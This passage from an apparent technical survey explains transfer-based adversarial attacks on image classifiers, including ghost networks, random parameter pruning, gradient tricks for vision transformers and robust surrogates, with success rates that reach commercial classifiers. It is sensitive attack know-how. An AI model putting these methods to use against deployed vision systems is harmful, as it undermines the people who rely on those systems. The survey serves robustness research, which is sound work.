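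Switching on the dropout layer that many networks already contain would be simpler, but it did not help transfer in Li and colleagues' preliminary experiments. They wanted variation at every level of the network, and existing dropout layers usually sit near the output. In Inception-v3, dropout comes just before the final classifier, so switching it on changes how the last features count towards each class but leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

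### Skip connection erosion

For residual networks, Li and colleagues multiply each skip connection by its own random number:

zᵢ₊₁ = λᵢ₊₁ · zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ)

Each λ comes from a uniform distribution between 1 − Λ and 1 + Λ. The derivative of the block becomes λ + f′, and for three blocks the product is

(λ₃ + f₃′)(λ₂ + f₂′)(λ₁ + f₁′)

The route that uses only skip connections now has the weight λ₁λ₂λ₃, and the route through the second module alone has the weight λ₁λ₃.

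Skip connection erosion is closely related to SGM. Since λ + f′ = λ(1 + f′/λ), and the common factor λ doesn't affect the gradient's signs, the backward pass works like SGM with a random decay factor of 1/λ in each block. For ResNet-50, Li and colleagues use Λ = 0.22, which puts this factor between 0.82 and 1.28. SGM works best on the same network with a factor of about 0.2, so skip connection erosion is a mild reweighting by comparison, and doesn't strongly favour either the modules or the skip connections.

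The change to the forward pass probably matters more. Every module after the first receives a slightly different input, so different ReLUs may switch on, and the predicted probabilities change too. If the modules' derivatives stayed the same, the product above would average over many ghosts to the ordinary (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′), because the λs are independent and have a mean of 1. The same is true of dropout erosion, as in the two-pixel example.

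### How small changes compound with depth

In ResNet-50, the weight of the skip-only route is a product of 16 random numbers, one for each residual block. With Λ = 0.22, this product can range from 0.78¹⁶ (about 0.02) to 1.22¹⁶ (about 24), but high and low values largely cancel, so about two thirds of draws give a product between 0.5 and 1.5.

Li and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on the ImageNet validation images as they increased Λ, and chose the value at which accuracy fell by about 10%.

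| Network | Type of erosion | Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Dropout | 0.006 |
| Inception-v4 | Dropout | 0.012 |
| ResNet-50 | Skip connection | 0.22 |
| ResNet-101 | Skip connection | 0.16 |
| ResNet-152 | Skip connection | 0.12 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Skip connection | 0.08 |

They expected deeper networks to be more sensitive to erosion, because the random factors multiply. The ResNets fit this expectation well. For n blocks, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of roughly Λ · √(n/3), or 0.51, 0.53 and 0.49 for the three ResNets in order of depth. The accuracy rule therefore allows about the same total distortion in each. The two Inception networks do not fit, because the deeper one, Inception-v4, tolerates twice as much dropout as the other.

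An attacker can apply this rule with only the surrogate and some labelled images, whereas tuning SGM's γ requires a second network. But the rule is based only on accuracy, so the chosen Λ may not be the best for transfer.

### A new ghost at every step

An attacker could make ten ghosts and average them at each step, as in an ordinary ensemble attack. Li and colleagues propose a cheaper option, the longitudinal ensemble, which spreads the ghosts over the steps of the attack:

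1. Draw new random numbers for every block.
2. Run the resulting ghost network on the current image and backpropagate as usual.
3. Use the gradient for one step of I-FGSM or MI-FGSM.
4. Discard the random numbers and start again from the new image.

A ten-step attack needs ten forward and backward passes, the same as an attack on the original network. Averaging ten networks at each step would need a hundred. The attacker can also combine the two approaches by averaging ten new ghosts at each step, which uses a hundred different ghosts over the ten steps with the same amount of computation as a standard ensemble of ten networks.

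Li and colleagues compared these options on 5,000 ImageNet images that all nine of their networks classify correctly, with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives success rates in percent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged over the other eight networks, three of which had ensemble adversarial training.

| Attacked networks | Gradients per step | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
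| Original ResNet-50 | 1 | 16.3 | 29.4 |
| One ghost for all steps | 1 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| Ten ghosts, one per step | 1 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Ten ghosts, averaged at every step | 10 | 28.8 | 44.5 |
| A hundred ghosts, ten new ones averaged at every step | 10 | 35.9 | 50.6 |

A single ghost is a much worse surrogate than the original network. Li and colleagues attribute this to its lower accuracy. The attack can also exploit that ghost's random numbers, which no target shares. When the numbers change at every step, later steps are likely to undo a pixel change that worked for only one draw, while changes that work for most draws build up.

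The benefit varies between surrogates. With I-FGSM, using one ghost per step raised the average from 5.3% to only 6.3% for Inception-v3, and from 7.3% to 10.0% for Inception-v4. Averaging ten ghosts at every step did no better on these two networks and needed ten times as much computation. With a hundred ghosts, ResNet-152 reached 60.1%, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both reached 35.9%. The paper does not explain this difference.

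The experiment also doesn't test the original network with ten gradients per step, for example from ten randomly resized copies of the image, so the last two rows can't show that ghosts are the best use of the extra computation.

### Adding ghosts to stronger attacks

Dong and colleagues won the attack track of the 2017 NeurIPS adversarial competition by running MI-FGSM on eight networks together. Li and colleagues repeated this attack with ghost networks added, on 5,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. Average success against the competition's three best defences rose from 33.6% to 39.6%. Success rose by 9.1 and 7.8 points against the defences ranked second and third, but only from 13.6% to 14.8% against the winning defence.

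Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) also used ghost networks to improve a targeted attack in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*. Their base attack on ResNet-50 already used momentum, diverse inputs and gradient smoothing, and ran for 400 steps at 16/255. Adding skip connection erosion raised the success rate from 74.9% to 85.9% against DenseNet-121, from 62.8% to 80.7% against VGG-16 and from 10.9% to 24.9% against Inception-v3. These gains are larger than those in the untargeted experiment, possibly because 400 steps allow many more ghost networks than ten steps do, although nobody has tested this separately.

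### Randomizing features

Li and colleagues suggested that eroding other layers, such as batch normalization, might also work. Several later attacks randomize other parts of the surrogate. The simplest, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), adds random noise to the values between layers, which needs no extra gradient computations.

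Clean Feature Mixup, an attack from 2023, blends the features of the altered image with stored features of other, unaltered images at randomly chosen layers, so the perturbation has to produce the chosen class despite this noise. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, add a second disturbance that the attack learns as it runs. The backward pass that computes the image's gradient also computes a gradient for the features, which is used to move them in the direction that most hinders the attack. The method perturbs only deeper layers, selecting each with probability 0.1 at each step.

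With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the base attack averaged 49.4% targeted success on ten convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 itself. Clean Feature Mixup raised this to 74.6%, and the learned disturbance raised it to 77.4%, so most of the improvement came from the random mixing. The full attack took 1.54 seconds per image, compared with 1.23 for the base attack.

Too much mixing makes the attack fail. When Liang and colleagues perturbed all the eligible layers at every step, the surrogate's accuracy on clean images fell to 3.8% and the attack's success rate to nearly zero. When they applied only the learned disturbance to those layers, accuracy stayed at 65.3% and the attack remained stable.

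### Pruning parameters at random

The best-tested of the newer methods removes parameters instead of features. In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that adversarial examples depend on a small number of the surrogate's parameters. They made targeted examples on ResNet-50 with several attacks, then set the 0.5% of parameters that mattered most for each example to zero. On the pruned network, the success rate of Clean Feature Mixup fell from 98.0% to 51.3%, and the success rate of a simpler attack with random resizing fell from 98.7% to 28.6%. Removing the least important 0.5% changed nothing. These results don't fully support the suspicion, because a network that has lost its most important parameters may be bad at recognizing the chosen class in any image.

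Their Random Parameter Pruning Attack (RaPA) sets each parameter in the normalization and fully connected layers to zero with probability p (0.05 for ResNet-50), choosing again at random for every gradient computation. At each step it averages the gradients of several pruned variants, five in the main experiments, and updates the image as usual. A normalization layer multiplies each channel (one of the feature maps in a layer) by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. When the scale is zero, the channel has the same value at every position for every image. Pruning a scale therefore disables a whole channel, while dropout erosion removes individual values.

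Su and colleagues argue that random pruning spreads the attack's dependence over more parameters. For a small p, they approximate the average loss over random draws as

L + (p(1 − p)/2) · Σᵢ (∂²L/∂θᵢ²) · θᵢ²

where the θᵢ are the parameters and each term of the sum measures one parameter's importance. The argument has gaps. The approximation leaves out the term −p · Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) · θᵢ, which shrinks no faster than the one it keeps as p becomes small. Dividing the surviving parameters by 1 − p, as dropout erosion does with features, would have removed it. And the remaining sum penalizes the total importance of all parameters, which is the same whether a few of them or many contribute to it.

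The experimental results are stronger. The table gives average targeted success rates in percent at 16/255. The averages for the ten convolutional networks include the surrogate. The other six targets are five vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions.

| Surrogate | Targets | Clean Feature Mixup | RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ten convolutional | 86.5 | 89.0 |
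| ResNet-50 | Transformers and CLIP | 32.2 | 45.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Ten convolutional | 75.6 | 86.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Transformers and CLIP | 22.3 | 40.3 |
| Inception-v3 | Ten convolutional | 54.9 | 68.0 |
| Inception-v3 | Transformers and CLIP | 19.2 | 27.8 |

Every attack in this comparison ran for 1,000 steps with five gradient computations each, or 5,000 per image, so the table gives little indication of what RaPA achieves in ten steps. Long untargeted attacks left little room for improvement, since Clean Feature Mixup already averaged 98.2%.

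The effect of pruning ResNet-50 depended heavily on which layers were pruned. Across all 16 targets, the base attack with random resizing averaged 42.0%. Pruning only the normalization layers raised this to 72.1%, and pruning only the convolutions raised it to 65.1%. Pruning only the fully connected layer, the last layer of a ResNet, gave 41.1%, so randomness at the end of the network did not improve transfer. Li and colleagues found the same with existing dropout layers.

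The pruning also has to be random. When Su and colleagues masked the most important parameters instead, at four strengths from 0.001% to 1%, every version did worse than the base attack. With random pruning, the average success rate rose until p reached 0.05 and then fell. As p increased, the variants' predictions differed more from each other but became less accurate, so the best p balances variety against accuracy.

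Su and colleagues also added ghost networks to the random-resizing attack and measured an average of 29.7%, compared with 42.0% for that attack alone. Qin and colleagues instead found large gains from ghost networks in a similar targeted attack on ResNet-50. The two teams used different targets and numbers of steps, but neither difference obviously explains the opposite results.

### Do attackers still need separately trained networks?

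Li and colleagues conclude that the number of different networks is essential for transfer, but that it is less necessary to train them independently. Part of their evidence is a measurement of how much the networks disagree. They trained three ResNet-50s separately, made three ghosts from one of them, and compared the class probabilities that each pair produced on the ImageNet validation images. For two sets of probabilities X and Y with the average Z, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

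JSD = ½ · D(X‖Z) + ½ · D(Y‖Z)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when the two networks agree exactly. If one gives a cat 90% and a dog 10%, and the other gives each 50%, it is about 0.10.

The ghosts differed from each other at least as much as the separately trained networks did. But erosion had lowered the ghosts' accuracy by about 10%, and random mistakes also count as disagreement. The measurement used only predictions on clean images, so the ghosts could still share weaknesses that come from their common weights.

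Li and colleagues made a more informative comparison by directly testing attacks that use the same three trained ResNet-50s, with and without ghosts. The attacks in every row except the first compute three gradients per step. Success rates are percentages averaged over all nine networks, including the surrogate.

| Trained ResNet-50s | Ghosts | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25.5 | 37.2 |
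| 3 | None | 33.6 | 46.8 |
| 1 | 30 | 38.3 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 41.1 | 54.3 |

Thirty ghost networks made from one trained network beat three trained networks, and training two more networks to make ghosts from added less than 3 points. The conclusion is therefore well supported for extra copies of the same architecture.

It does not extend to different architectures. In another experiment, Li and colleagues attacked five of their six ordinary networks together and tested the sixth, and used all six against the three defended networks. Averaged over the same eight targets as in the ResNet-50 experiment, these attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with I-FGSM and no ghosts. A hundred ghosts of ResNet-50 reached only 35.9%, although they needed ten gradients per step instead of five or six. Adding ghosts to the mixed ensemble raised its average to 52.4%, so the two kinds of variety complement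 each other. In the 2026 benchmark, ghost networks trail most other ensemble attacks, which Wang and colleagues also attribute to a lack of diversity.

RaPA also works better with several trained networks than with one. Against the transformers and CLIP, it succeeded 45.0% of the time with ResNet-50 alone and 63.3% with five different trained networks. Its lead over Clean Feature Mixup shrank from 12.8 points with ResNet-50 to 2.6 with the five networks.

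Attackers can also rotate trained networks from step to step, as the longitudinal ensemble rotates ghosts. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-step attack with momentum and a budget of 16/255, using four networks chosen at random from 20 pretrained ones at each step. The attack succeeded on average 88.4% of the time against eight targets, compared with 72.6% for four fixed networks with the same computation per step. Attacking all 20 at every step took five times as much computation and reached 93.2%.

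Using different architectures helped here too. Adversarial examples made with four fixed ResNets of different depths fooled a vision transformer 51.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% for those made with a ResNet, a VGG, a DenseNet and a dual path network. Yang and colleagues trained none of these networks. For ImageNet, many trained networks are free to download, so the need to train several surrogates, which motivated ghost networks, has largely disappeared. It remains for attackers whose target does a task with few public networks.

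## Transformers and networks without ReLU or skip connections

Most of the surrogates described so far are convolutional networks with ReLUs, but many pretrained networks that attackers can download are vision transformers. A transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts a 224×224-pixel picture into 196 patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that 12 successive blocks update. An extra class token gathers the information used to classify the picture. Each block contains an attention module, which passes information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), two fully connected layers that process each token separately.

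### Two skip connections per block

A skip connection runs around each of the two modules:

z′ = z + Att(z)

z_out = z′ + MLP(z′)

SGM multiplies the gradient by γ at both modules, so the derivative of the block becomes

(1 + γ·MLP′)(1 + γ·Att′) = 1 + γ·Att′ + γ·MLP′ + γ²·MLP′·Att′

The weights follow the same rule as in a ResNet, so for SGM a transformer with 12 blocks is a residual network with 24 residual modules. Wang, Mo and colleagues, who made this extension, used γ = 0.6. This value reduces the mean number of modules on a gradient path from 12 to 9 if every module passes the gradient on as strongly as its skip connection.

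The same formula applies to MLP-Mixer, a network that replaces attention with another MLP but keeps both skip connections. With MLP-Mixer as the surrogate, adding SGM to an attack with diverse inputs raised the success rate by 10.4 points against the transformer ConViT-B and by 7.3 points against VGG16.

Inception-v3 has no skip connections, but a typical block sends its input along four parallel paths and combines the results. One path has a single convolution, one has pooling and a convolution, and the others have two and three convolutions. Wang, Mo and colleagues multiply a path's gradient by γ once for each layer with trained weights. Pooling has none, so the four paths have the weights γ, γ, γ² and γ³. A factor common to all paths doesn't affect the gradient's signs, so these weights are equivalent to 1, 1, γ and γ², and the two short paths serve as the skip connection.

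### What SGM gains on these surrogates

Wang, Mo and colleagues combined SGM with 35 base attacks, using 5,000 ImageNet images, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates in percent for PGD without and with SGM. ConViT-B and TNT-S are transformers, and Visformer-S mixes attention with convolutions.

| Target | From ViT-B | From Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 16.3 → 21.0 | 29.7 → 45.4 |
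| ResNet-152 | 8.0 → 10.3 | 13.8 → 20.8 |
| SENet-154 | 7.6 → 10.7 | 11.8 → 20.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 7.6 → 9.1 | 29.6 → 44.9 |
| ConViT-B | 17.1 → 22.7 | 2.1 → 3.6 |
| TNT-S | 26.0 → 32.6 | 10.0 → 17.2 |
| Visformer-S | 7.3 → 10.5 | 5.8 → 11.3 |

SGM raises the success rate in every row, but the rates stay very low when the adversarial examples are made on one family of networks and tested on another. Even with SGM, nine in ten adversarial examples made on ViT-B fail against ResNet-152. A stronger base attack helps more than SGM does. One that transforms each block of the image differently fooled ResNet-152 with 28.2% of the examples made on ViT-B, and adding SGM raised this to 36.5%. For examples made on Inception-v3 and tested on VGG16, SGM raised the same attack's success rate from 44.9% to 80.6%.

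The largest gain reported for ViT-B is probably a mistake. SGM appears to raise one feature-level attack's success rate against ConViT-B from 9.0% to 58.4%. But someone seems to have copied the wrong row, because its results with SGM match those of a different attack, combined with a different method, on all ten targets.

SGM adds little to Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), an attack designed for transformers. Adding it raised the success rate from 39.5% to 41.0% against TNT-S and from 26.0% to 30.4% against VGG16. Wang, Mo and colleagues have also applied SGM to language models, most of which are transformers too.

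### Transfer between the two families

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that adversarial examples made on transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse. The attacks in this test used only a network's outputs. The paper suggests that their perturbations mostly disturb local features, to which transformers are less sensitive.

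Gradient attacks show the same asymmetry. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of images and ViT on 14.5%. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 39.4% success rate from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 with the same perturbation budget and number of steps.

Low transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 is partly due to the difference in architecture, but ViT-B/16 is also hard to fool with examples made on other transformers. In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, examples made on the transformer PiT-B fooled ResNet-50 39.4% of the time but ViT-B/16 only 26.6% of the time. For examples made on Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, the rates were 28.8% and 21.3%.

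### Why LinBP and BPA have little to change

LinBP removes ReLU masks, and BPA replaces the derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling. ViT-B/16 contains neither kind of layer. Its MLPs use the activation function GELU,

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The derivative is already smooth. It is 0.5 at z = 0, rises to about 1.13 near z = 1.4 and falls to about −0.13 near z = −1.4. This is almost the same shape as the SiLU derivative that BPA substitutes, so a transformer's ordinary gradient already has most of what BPA adds to a ReLU network.

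An attacker could adapt LinBP to the MLPs by setting the GELU derivative to 1 everywhere. Attention is harder to linearize because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. From each token, the module computes a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to obtain a score for every pair of tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

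where d is the length of a query. The output is A · V, a weighted average of the values. The softmax passes back some gradient to every score, so there is no mask to remove. The attacks designed for transformers instead weaken the gradient through the attention weights.

### Treating attention weights as constants

By the product rule, the gradient of A · V has one part that passes through the values V and another that passes through the attention weights A. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Pay No Attention (PNA) attack, which sets the part through the weights to zero. This leaves the forward pass unchanged and treats A as a constant in the backward pass.

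Suppose that a token gives the weights 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens with the values 2 and −1, so its output is 1.7. Brightening one pixel by one unit raises the first value by 1 and lowers the first token's score by 4. The change in the value contributes 0.9 to the gradient. The change in the weights contributes

0.9 · 0.1 · (2 − (−1)) · (−4) = −1.08

The ordinary gradient is −0.18 and PNA's is 0.9, so an attack that follows the sign moves the pixel the other way.

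Wei and colleagues divided the 12 attention modules of ViT-B/16 into three groups and tried all eight combinations of including or skipping their gradients. I-FGSM's average success rate was 29.9% with all the attention gradients and 42.5% with none. In a separate test, PNA raised the average success rate from 10.6% to 18.8% against ordinary convolutional networks and from 5.5% to 11.0% against defended ones.

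"Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers" argues that attention weights are highly specific to one model, and that skipping their gradient, as its Pay No Attention (PNA) attack does, lets the attack treat each patch individually instead of relying on interactions between patches. The second claim is too strong, because the fixed weights still carry each token's gradient back to every token it attended to. PNA removes only the interactions that come from changing the attention pattern.

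PNA also works well with SGM. In addition to PNA, the full attack by Wei and colleagues uses a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step and rewards larger perturbations. Combining this attack with SGM (γ = 0.5 on the MLPs) raised success against ordinary convolutional networks to 52.3%, from 31.7% with SGM alone. An attacker can therefore cut the gradient through the attention weights completely while only reducing the gradient through the MLPs.

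### Removing extreme token gradients

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, proposed TGR because they suspected that tokens with extreme gradients reflect features specific to the surrogate. In every block, TGR changes the gradient at three places:

- At the attention weights, it multiplies the gradient by 0.25, finds the largest and smallest entries for each attention head (one of several sets of attention weights computed in parallel), and sets the rows and columns containing them to zero.
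- At the layer that computes queries, keys and values, it multiplies the gradient by 0.75 and sets the gradients of the most extreme tokens to zero.
- At the MLP, it does the same with a factor of 0.25.

The scaling alone makes TGR resemble a mild version of PNA combined with SGM. Two of the factors shrink the gradient through the attention weights to about 19% of its size, while the gradient through the values keeps 75%. This overlap with SGM may be why adding it to TGR helps so little. The zeros affect far fewer entries, since ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens and deleting two rows and two columns removes about 2% of an attention map. Still, transfer improved when Zhang and colleagues deleted the single largest and smallest tokens rather than none, and declined when they deleted more than three of each.

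The next table shows their results averaged over seven other transformers and four ordinary convolutional networks. All the attacks use momentum, ten steps and a maximum perturbation of 16/255. CaiT-S is a deeper transformer.

| Surrogate → targets | Momentum only | SGM | PNA | TGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 → transformers | 49.9 | 58.9 | 62.8 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 → convolutional | 29.0 | 27.8 | 38.8 | 42.7 |
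| PiT-B → transformers | 36.7 | 61.6 | 63.9 | 78.7 |
| PiT-B → convolutional | 32.0 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 68.0 |
| CaiT-S → transformers | 70.1 | 81.5 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| CaiT-S → convolutional | 43.7 | 46.4 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Visformer-S → transformers | 42.5 | 37.3 | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Visformer-S → convolutional | 40.8 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 62.2 |

TGR is the best of the four in every row. SGM is much less consistent and does worse than momentum alone in three rows, whereas Wang, Mo and colleagues found gains in almost all cases. Zhang and colleagues kept the published settings of the methods they compared against, and a γ chosen for ResNets or DenseNets may be too small for some transformers.

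Most of TGR's benefit comes from applying it to attention. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, applying TGR only to the attention weights raised the average success rate against ordinary convolutional networks from 29.0% to 38.1%, while applying it only to the MLPs raised it to 30.0%. TGR can also work on the feature maps of a convolutional network. For examples transferred from a 152-layer ResNet to Inception-ResNet-v2, it raised the success rate from 50.8% with momentum to 67.6%.

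Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to lower gradient variance. In the four blocks nearest the input, the variance was 70.9 with momentum and 6.6 with TGR. But multiplying every gradient by 0.25 divides the variance by 16 without changing any signs, so much of this drop may have no effect on the attack. The measurement would need to correct for the gradient's overall size.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, normalize and rescale gradients instead of deleting extreme ones. They also adapt the attack to the image frequencies that transformers attend to. They report average improvements of 33.5% on transformers and 42.1% on convolutional networks. Later tests comparing the normalization (GNS) with TGR gave mixed results.

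### Virtual connections and adaptive scaling

After developing TGR, Zhang, Huang and colleagues reduced the gradients of different transformer components one at a time and found that the skip connections had the most influence on transfer. Their next method, Virtual Dense Connection (VDC), therefore adds shortcuts that carry gradients from deeper attention maps and MLPs directly to earlier blocks (*Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, 2024). These shortcuts make the backward pass more like that of a DenseNet. They exist only in the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same.

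The VDC paper reports improvements over earlier attacks of 8.2% between transformers and 7.2% from transformers to convolutional networks. However, when Wang, Mo and colleagues tested VDC and TGR with ViT-B as the surrogate, VDC had a lower success rate than TGR on all ten targets. Against VGG16, VDC succeeded 20.1% of the time and TGR 26.0%.

Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) returns to the largest token gradients but shrinks them instead of setting them to zero. Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, argue that these gradients often belong to important features, which TGR discards. In layer l, ATT multiplies them by

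γ + λ · (1 − √(var_l / var_{l+1}))

where var_l is the variance of the token gradients in that layer, γ is a fixed penalty between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Backpropagation reaches layer l+1 first. If the variance stays the same from there to layer l, the factor is γ. If it quadruples, the factor falls to γ − λ, which counteracts the growth. For attention, ATT applies the factor to the whole row and column of the largest entry. In the deep layers, it cuts the gradient through attention entirely, as PNA does everywhere.

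ATT also drops parts of the perturbation during the attack, mostly in patches that matter little to the surrogate, and drops more as the attack proceeds. The complete attack improved on earlier attacks by 10.1% on average, with gains of 4.9% against transformers and 12.8% against convolutional networks. It reached 58.3% against three defended convolutional networks. These figures do not isolate the effect of the milder scaling.

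*TESSER* (2025) instead scales each token's gradient according to its importance, which it estimates from the surrogate's intermediate features. It also smooths the perturbation to suppress fine-grained noise. In tests on 12 architectures, it beat ATT by 10.9% on convolutional networks and 7.2% on transformers.

### Changing attention in the forward pass

PNA, TGR, VDC and ATT's gradient scaling leave the surrogate's predictions unchanged. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR), which changes the forward pass in two kinds of places.

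In a few chosen blocks, FPR multiplies the attention weights by random numbers and applies a second softmax:

A′ = softmax(A ∗ M)

Each entry of M comes from a uniform distribution between 1 − d and 1 + d. For ViT-B, Ren and colleagues set d = 25 and use five of the 12 blocks. The method is drastic with these settings, though they call it a moderate alternative to dropping attention. If a token spreads its attention evenly, each weight is about 0.005. Multiplying these weights by numbers between −24 and 26 leaves all the products close to zero, so the second softmax keeps the weights nearly equal. But a weight of 0.5 becomes a number between −12 and 13, so the token receiving it usually ends up with almost all the attention or almost none.

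In both cases, the second softmax passes back very little gradient, so the change has partly the same effect as PNA. That doesn't fully explain its success, because when Ren and colleagues applied each method to the same five blocks, PNA averaged 60.6%, TGR 63.2% and the random attention maps 80.3%.

FPR's other change acts on the output E of every attention module and MLP. At step t of the attack, the network uses

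Êₜ = η · Êₜ₋₁ + s · Eₜ

with η = 0.3 and s = 0.8 for ViT-B. This is momentum applied to tokens instead of gradients. The stored part comes from the previous step, so it should carry no gradient, and the gradient through each module shrinks by a factor of 0.8. If the skip connection keeps its full weight, the backward pass is then SGM with γ = 0.8. On its own, the token momentum raised the average against convolutional networks from 50.2% to 79.6%. Such a mild form of SGM is unlikely to achieve this, so the stored tokens probably do most of the work.

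With both changes, attacks from ViT-B had an average success rate of 84.3% over 12 other networks, compared with 76.9% for TGR and 50.9% for momentum alone. FPR also combines well with image transformations, raising the success rate of one such attack from 69.1% to 90.4% against convolutional networks. In a test on 50 images, it fooled Baidu's commercial image classifier 86% of the time and Aliyun's 80% of the time. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, though, it reached only 50.7%, compared with 43.9% for momentum alone.

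Ren and colleagues tuned FPR's settings separately for each surrogate and used default settings for the other methods. Liu, Wang and colleagues later ran the same attacks from ViT-B/16, again with ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Both teams tested PiT-B, Visformer-S, Swin-T and VGG-16, and the table gives the average success rate across the four.

| Attack | Tests by Ren and colleagues | Tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues |
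|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| TGR | 73.7 | 67.0 |
| GNS | 75.3 | 59.6 |
| FPR | 81.9 | 63.6 |

The results for momentum agree almost exactly, so the networks and images are probably comparable. The other results differ by up to 18 points. FPR is the best attack in the tests in its own paper but does worse than TGR in the later ones. Differences in settings or code can evidently matter more than the differences between these methods.

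### Using redundant computation

Liu, Wang and colleagues observe that transformers often keep working after losing tokens, attention heads or hidden units. They use this spare capacity to vary the surrogate during the attack, much as ghost networks do, with several possible operations for each block.

The simplest operation sets a random share of the attention scores to zero before the softmax. This is called dropping attention, but a score of zero still receives some weight after the softmax, so the affected tokens get neutral attention instead of none. As the share grew, transfer improved and then declined, and the best share differed between targets. Another operation shuffles the attention patterns among the heads while leaving the values in place. A block can also include some tokens from the unaltered image, which worked best at a share of about 30% to 50%.

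For the MLP, the method averages several random dropout versions of the same layer. This closely follows dropout erosion, but the best dropout rate was 0.3, compared with about 0.01 in the Inception ghost networks. Transformers trained with dropout may tolerate more of it, and averaging several versions reduces the damage from dropout.

As it runs, the attack learns which operations to use in each block. It keeps a table of probabilities and raises the probability of operations that lead to a higher loss on the surrogate. Unlike the usual form of Xu and colleagues' path search, it doesn't need a second network.

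With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the complete method had an average success rate of 85.0% against seven other networks, compared with 47.9% for momentum alone and 64.2% for TGR. Against ResNet-50 its success rate was 77.7%, nearly twice that of momentum. PGN, which looks for images in flat regions of the loss and doesn't change the surrogate, came closer, with an average of 74.9%. On four models that process both images and text, the complete method led PGN by an average of only 2.2 points.

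The complete method also adds tokens that make the surrogate harder to fool. Before the attack, Liu, Wang and colleagues train these tokens on adversarial examples while leaving the network's weights unchanged. With 400 tokens trained separately for each image, the average success rate, including on the surrogate, rose from 54.1% to 68.3%. A single set of 400 tokens shared by all images reached 69.8% and needs training only once. Shared sets of 100 tokens or fewer lowered the success rate, which fell to 21.9% with 10 tokens.

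## Adversarially trained models as surrogates

Adversarial training, the leading defence, changes a network's weights to make it harder to fool. A small amount of it can make a network a much better surrogate, even though each attack step then has less effect on that network. With more adversarial training, the benefit fades or reverses.

### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that keep the average loss on the training images low. Adversarial training searches for weights that keep it low even after an attacker has altered every image within a training budget ε:

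min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, which trainers usually approximate with a few PGD steps. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran seven attack steps before each weight update on their CIFAR-10 networks, which takes about eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

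The training budget sets the degree of robustness. For a small ε, the inner maximum is approximately

J + ε · ‖∇ₓJ‖₂

so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on long gradients. In the two-pixel network, the loss is 4 and the gradient is (3, 1), so a training budget of 0.1 lets the inner attack raise the loss to about 4.32. A larger ε makes the penalty heavier, and ε = 0 gives ordinary training.

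These budgets limit the L2 norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas the attack budgets given so far limit the change to each pixel value separately. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.1 spread evenly over them changes each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level out of 255, although the inner attack may instead concentrate the change on a few pixels. A budget of 3 spread evenly changes each value by about two levels. An attack at 16/255 can produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of 24, so training at 0.1 provides almost no protection against it.

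### The best training budget

Springer and colleagues compared ten ResNet-50 surrogates trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. They attacked 1,000 images, one from each class, and assigned each image a different class as the target. The attack ran for 300 steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and combined momentum, diverse inputs and gradient smoothing. It used the logit loss, which directly raises the target class's score.

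Targeted success against every convolutional target peaked at a training budget of about 0.1. Against transformer targets, it peaked at roughly 0.5 to 1. A small training budget also improved the untargeted success rate against convolutional networks.

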